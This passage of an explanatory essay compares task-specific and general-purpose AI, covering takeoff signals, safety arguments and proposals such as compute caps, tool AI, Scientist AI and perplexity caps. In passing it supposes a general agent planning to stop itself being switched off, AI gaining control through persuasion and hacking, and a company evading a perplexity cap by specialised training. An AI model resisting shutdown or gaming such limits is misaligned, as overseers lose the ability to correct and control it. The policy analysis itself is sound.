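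Reed would probably object most strongly to the assumption that work automatically leaves behind useful data. Farboodi and colleagues accept that some tasks have a "cold start" problem, in which AI can't do the task at all and companies have to pay experts to produce training data. They expect companies to solve this with more human labelling, workplace recording and systems that learn from video. If they do, the data shortage Reed describes would delay the explosion but not prevent it. The explosion would still be publicly visible, because the data would come from work throughout the economy.

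### Compared with a general-purpose takeoff

People who expect a takeoff led by general-purpose models usually expect AI research to be automated first. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Patel expects that once AI can do this research, a single year will bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, along with models as broadly capable as people. Other kinds of work would quickly follow, because the same models would do them all.

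With task-specific systems, the order in which tasks were automated would depend much more on the tasks themselves. Engineers would start with valuable tasks that have good records and clear standards of success, such as translation or reading scans. They would leave dementia care or negotiation until later, even if they had already automated AI research, because each task would still need its own data and system. The economy would change while AI research was still speeding up, whereas a general-purpose takeoff could advance far inside a few companies before it affected most jobs.

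A general-purpose takeoff could look similar to a task-specific one if general-purpose models improve unevenly. Farboodi and colleagues also study an economy in which data from "core" tasks, such as software, help a lot with other core tasks but only a little with tasks outside the core. Companies automate the core first. Stronger links within the core can delay automation everywhere else, because machines earn more in the core, so companies keep them there. A general-purpose takeoff might then produce rapid progress in software for years while most other work changed slowly, which is close to what Reed predicts.

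### Telling the cases apart

The total number of automated tasks is a poor sign of a takeoff, because hiring can make it grow in the same way as better tools. Spending on AI tools is not much better. According to Patel, spending by the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August, but this doesn't show how much sooner the next system arrived. The observations in the table would be more useful.

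| What to observe | Independent systems | Tools for AI research | General builder or general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering work needed for a new task | Stays about the same | Falls in many fields at once | Falls to almost nothing |
| Other tasks after a breakthrough on one | No change | Faster progress, if the breakthrough helps engineers | Many improve at about the same time |
| Tasks that nobody has prepared data for | No progress | No progress | Rapid progress |
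| Pattern of job losses | One occupation at a time | AI engineering tasks first, then one occupation at a time | Many occupations at once |

The row on tasks without prepared data is the most informative, because either hiring or better tools could explain falling costs. Researchers could test it by keeping a set of real jobs secret from AI developers and checking each year how well new systems do them. If scores on public benchmarks rose quickly while performance on the secret jobs barely changed, Reed would probably be right.

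Such signs can be hard to interpret. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly they predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. That could be an early sign that AI is speeding up AI research, but gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, so when it solved the problem, the gains from two years of human research and a backlog of computing power may have arrived together. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks other explanations should have to be more convincing.

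Even if AI did cause the faster progress, we would learn little from the measurement about how widely that progress spread. OpenAI took the test text from its own code, and programming is where Reed most expects models to improve without help from the rest of the economy. Reed would find it much harder to explain an equally sharp improvement at predicting what nurses or site managers do next, in records that no developer had trained on.

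## Would a world with only task-specific AI be safer, and could it last?

People would probably be less likely to lose control of an AI system in a world with only task-specific AI, but they could still misuse AI or use it to gain power over others. Such a world would be hard to maintain, because general-purpose models are cheaper for many jobs and regulators have no agreed way to measure how general a system is. The best-known proposals for safer AI would limit how independently a system acts or how much computing power it uses, but would still allow systems that do many tasks.

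### Why narrow systems could be safer

A chess program has no information about its owner or its power supply, so it can't form a plan to stop someone switching it off. A general agent that manages a company's computers could form such a plan, if only because it can't finish its work if it is switched off. Drexler's AI services have a similar safeguard, since each one stops when it has delivered its result.

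People can also check many narrow systems quite easily. They can compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather, or test a predicted protein structure in a laboratory, and so learn where the system tends to fail. It is much harder to check an agent that has made thousands of decisions in several fields while running a project. Even simple checks become less reliable as people grow to trust a system and look less carefully. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that a summary of a plan may also leave out a drawback that people would have cared about.

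To take control away from people, an AI system would probably need to be good at many things, such as planning, persuasion and hacking. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. If the abilities are in separate systems, someone has to connect them, which gives other people a chance to notice and object.

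### One dangerous skill

One superhuman skill may be enough for serious misuse. Jones gives the example of someone hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering. He argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms, because damaging one link can break the whole chain.

Under the weak-link formula, disrupting a task can reduce output by much more than improving it raises output. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and σ is 1/2. If AI makes one task ten times more productive, total output rises by 10 per cent. If an attack cuts the same task to a tenth of its usual level, total output falls by 47 per cent. With σ at 0.3, the gain is only 5 per cent and the loss is 74 per cent.

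Real losses would be smaller if companies had inventory or backup systems, and they would end once someone repaired the damage. Defenders can also use the same tools as attackers. For example, a program that finds security flaws lets software companies patch them, if they run it before attackers do and their customers install the patches in time.

Jones's argument shows that task-specific AI can be dangerous, but not that it is more dangerous than general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model could have the same harmful skill and also help with every other step of an attack. A person using a task-specific system would have to do those steps alone or find other tools for them. But a task-specific system may be small and cheap to run, which would make it easier to copy and harder for regulators to find.

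### Power and unintended interactions

The owner of an essential system could become very powerful. Suppose the only alternative to one company's system is for people to do the task at a tenth of the speed. In the ten-task economy, losing the system would cut output by 47 per cent, so customers might pay almost the value of that lost output to keep it, although it does only a tenth of the work. A second supplier would bring the price down.

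Aguirre worries that general AI would concentrate power in a few companies. Separate systems might spread that power among more companies, since each could specialise. But narrow systems could still help a government control its people. Surveillance software and autonomous drones could replace many informers and soldiers, some of whom might have refused orders.

Systems that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern cites navigation apps, which can make traffic worse by sending each driver along the fastest route. This is an example of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows everyone down.

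Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, so the journey takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes. An app finds a shortcut between the routes that lets drivers use both narrow roads instead of the wide ones. The first driver to try it takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Once all 4,000 use it, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and anyone who goes back to an old route takes 85.

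A test with one driver would have shown the app saving 25 minutes. To find the problem, engineers would have to test what happens when everyone uses it. They could then build a different system, still task-specific, that manages traffic for the whole city. Narrow systems can therefore avoid some of these harms if people define the tasks well, but someone has to notice how the systems affect one another.

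### Proposals to limit AI

Aguirre wants governments to prevent companies from building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence until, in the words of Keep the Future Human, "we can guarantee they are secure". He proposes four measures:

- Companies would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
- Governments would set hard caps on both uses, and security features in AI chips could help to enforce them.
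- Developers of systems that are high in all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while developers of more limited systems could get protection from this liability.
- The most capable systems would need strong guarantees of safety before anyone built or released them, while weaker or more specialised ones would face lighter rules.

Aguirre would still encourage "Tool AI", meaning powerful systems that lack the dangerous combination. Such a system could be both intelligent and general, as long as people closely supervised it. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* recommends building many such forms of AI, and Aguirre accepts that people may later choose to build more independent ones.

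The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, also argues for tool AI. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he defines it as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. He wants governments to set safety standards for AI, as they do for medicines, and to require companies to show that they can control a system before releasing it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. Scientists could use it for research. It could also check AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. Although Scientist AI would be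 non-agentic, it would not be task-specific, since it would need broad knowledge to predict the effects of many kinds of action.

| Proposal | What it limits | Could one system do many tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and computing power | Yes, if it lacks the full combination and stays under the caps |
| Tegmark | Systems that people can't show they control | Yes, if its developer can show control |
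| Bengio and colleagues | Goals and independent action | Yes, it could answer questions on any subject |
| Only task-specific AI | The number of tasks a system can do | No |

### Would tools become agents?

The idea of tool AI is older than these proposals. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would score best, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent takes the action itself. Google Maps, for instance, suggests a route that the driver can ignore, and Karnofsky saw no reason why such a program would trick anyone.

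Gwern argues that agents will replace tools, partly because people are slow. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, better software can never make decisions more than twice as fast. A rival that removes the person avoids this limit but has less chance to catch mistakes. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

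Human input can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next. It can also answer questions, as a tool does, whenever acting would not help. An agent with enough experience to learn when to act should therefore do at least as well as a tool.

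Events support the economic argument. The strongest models of 2026 work as agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies make them agentic because users want it. The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that modern AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. That training involves no actions in the world, but reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts has since added a great deal to that intelligence.

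A tool AI might recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act directly. A broad planner could recommend this, but a protein predictor can only output protein structures.

Gwern's argument is about agency, and a narrow system can also be an agent. A self-driving car, for example, only drives, but it acts without waiting for approval. Competition could therefore lead to a world of task-specific agents that act without human approval. They would lack the broad abilities that Aguirre fears, but people would lose the chance to check each decision.

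### Would narrow systems stay narrow?

Cost is the main pressure towards generality. In Barnett's example, automating 100 tasks with separate systems costs about 90 times as much as adapting one general model to them. If all companies agreed to build only narrow systems, any of them could save a lot of money by secretly breaking the agreement. The temptation would be weaker if learning one task helped little with others, because the general model would then need expensive extra training for each task.

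Aguirre proposes controlling computing power, which is easier to track than software because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. But a cap on computing power limits the size of a training run, not the number of tasks the model can do. It could block a very large weather model while allowing a smaller model that writes code, gives legal advice and plans experiments.

A fixed cap would also become weaker over time. If the gains from better data and better models in Patel and Han's small experiment multiply, a model trained in 2025 under a cap set in 2019 could match one that would have needed 44 times as much computing power in 2019. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that different kinds of training turn computing power into ability at different rates. Two models trained with the same total computing power could therefore differ greatly in ability.

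Regulators could instead try to measure generality directly by testing a system on a list of 100 tasks, but the score would depend on which tasks were on the list. A language model that passes every office task and fails every physical one would score 50 if the list were split evenly between the two, and 90 if it had 90 office tasks and 10 physical ones.

Testing a system only as it is sold could also mislead regulators. Suppose a company adapts a general model to translation and trains it to refuse everything else. The model might pass only 5 of the 100 tasks, yet pass 60 after a day of further training. A better test would measure how many tasks the system can do after a fixed amount of adaptation. This would match the usual idea of narrow AI as AI that is hard to adapt to other work, but regulators would need access to the model's parameters. They would also have to decide how much adaptation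 to try and how many tasks a system must pass to count as general.

Even this test would miss a network of narrow systems that together can do almost anything. To limit generality itself, regulators would have to test combinations of systems, and 100 systems can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

### A cap on text prediction

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting AI by a different measure, how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance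 or what the penalties would be.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to this power, so a lower score means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

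*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, e^(−200). If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 2 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other divides it into 125 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.6 and its perplexity is 5.0, although it predicts the passage no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but companies would still have to agree on a secret test text.

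Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work with other companies on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, so the score does not change when reinforcement learning later teaches the model to write code or solve science problems.

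Pretraining scores can miss gains in capability. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining scores, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast AI would still progress under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download and that have the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95 per cent range from 35 to 75. If leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over, especially if a cap made companies put more effort into other kinds of training.

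A cap on perplexity would not cover task-specific systems that don't work with text. A weather model calculates temperatures and winds, so it doesn't assign a probability to the next word. If regulators treated it as guessing at random among 100,000 tokens, its perplexity would be 100,000 and it would look less capable than any language model. Some protein-design programs predict amino acids one at a time, so researchers can calculate their perplexity. But there are only 20 standard amino acids, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 20, and these programs' scores can't be compared with scores on English text.

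This gap matters little for the proposal's stated purpose of limiting superintelligence, and Pachocki wants companies to use other measurements too. It would matter more if companies responded to a cap by building specialised systems. A company could take a language model just below the limit and train it intensively on one dangerous skill. Measuring its perplexity again might not reveal the danger, because specialised training can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, as it did in the experiments with mathematics and programming. Regulators would have to test for the skill itself, for example by checking whether the system can break into a practice computer network.
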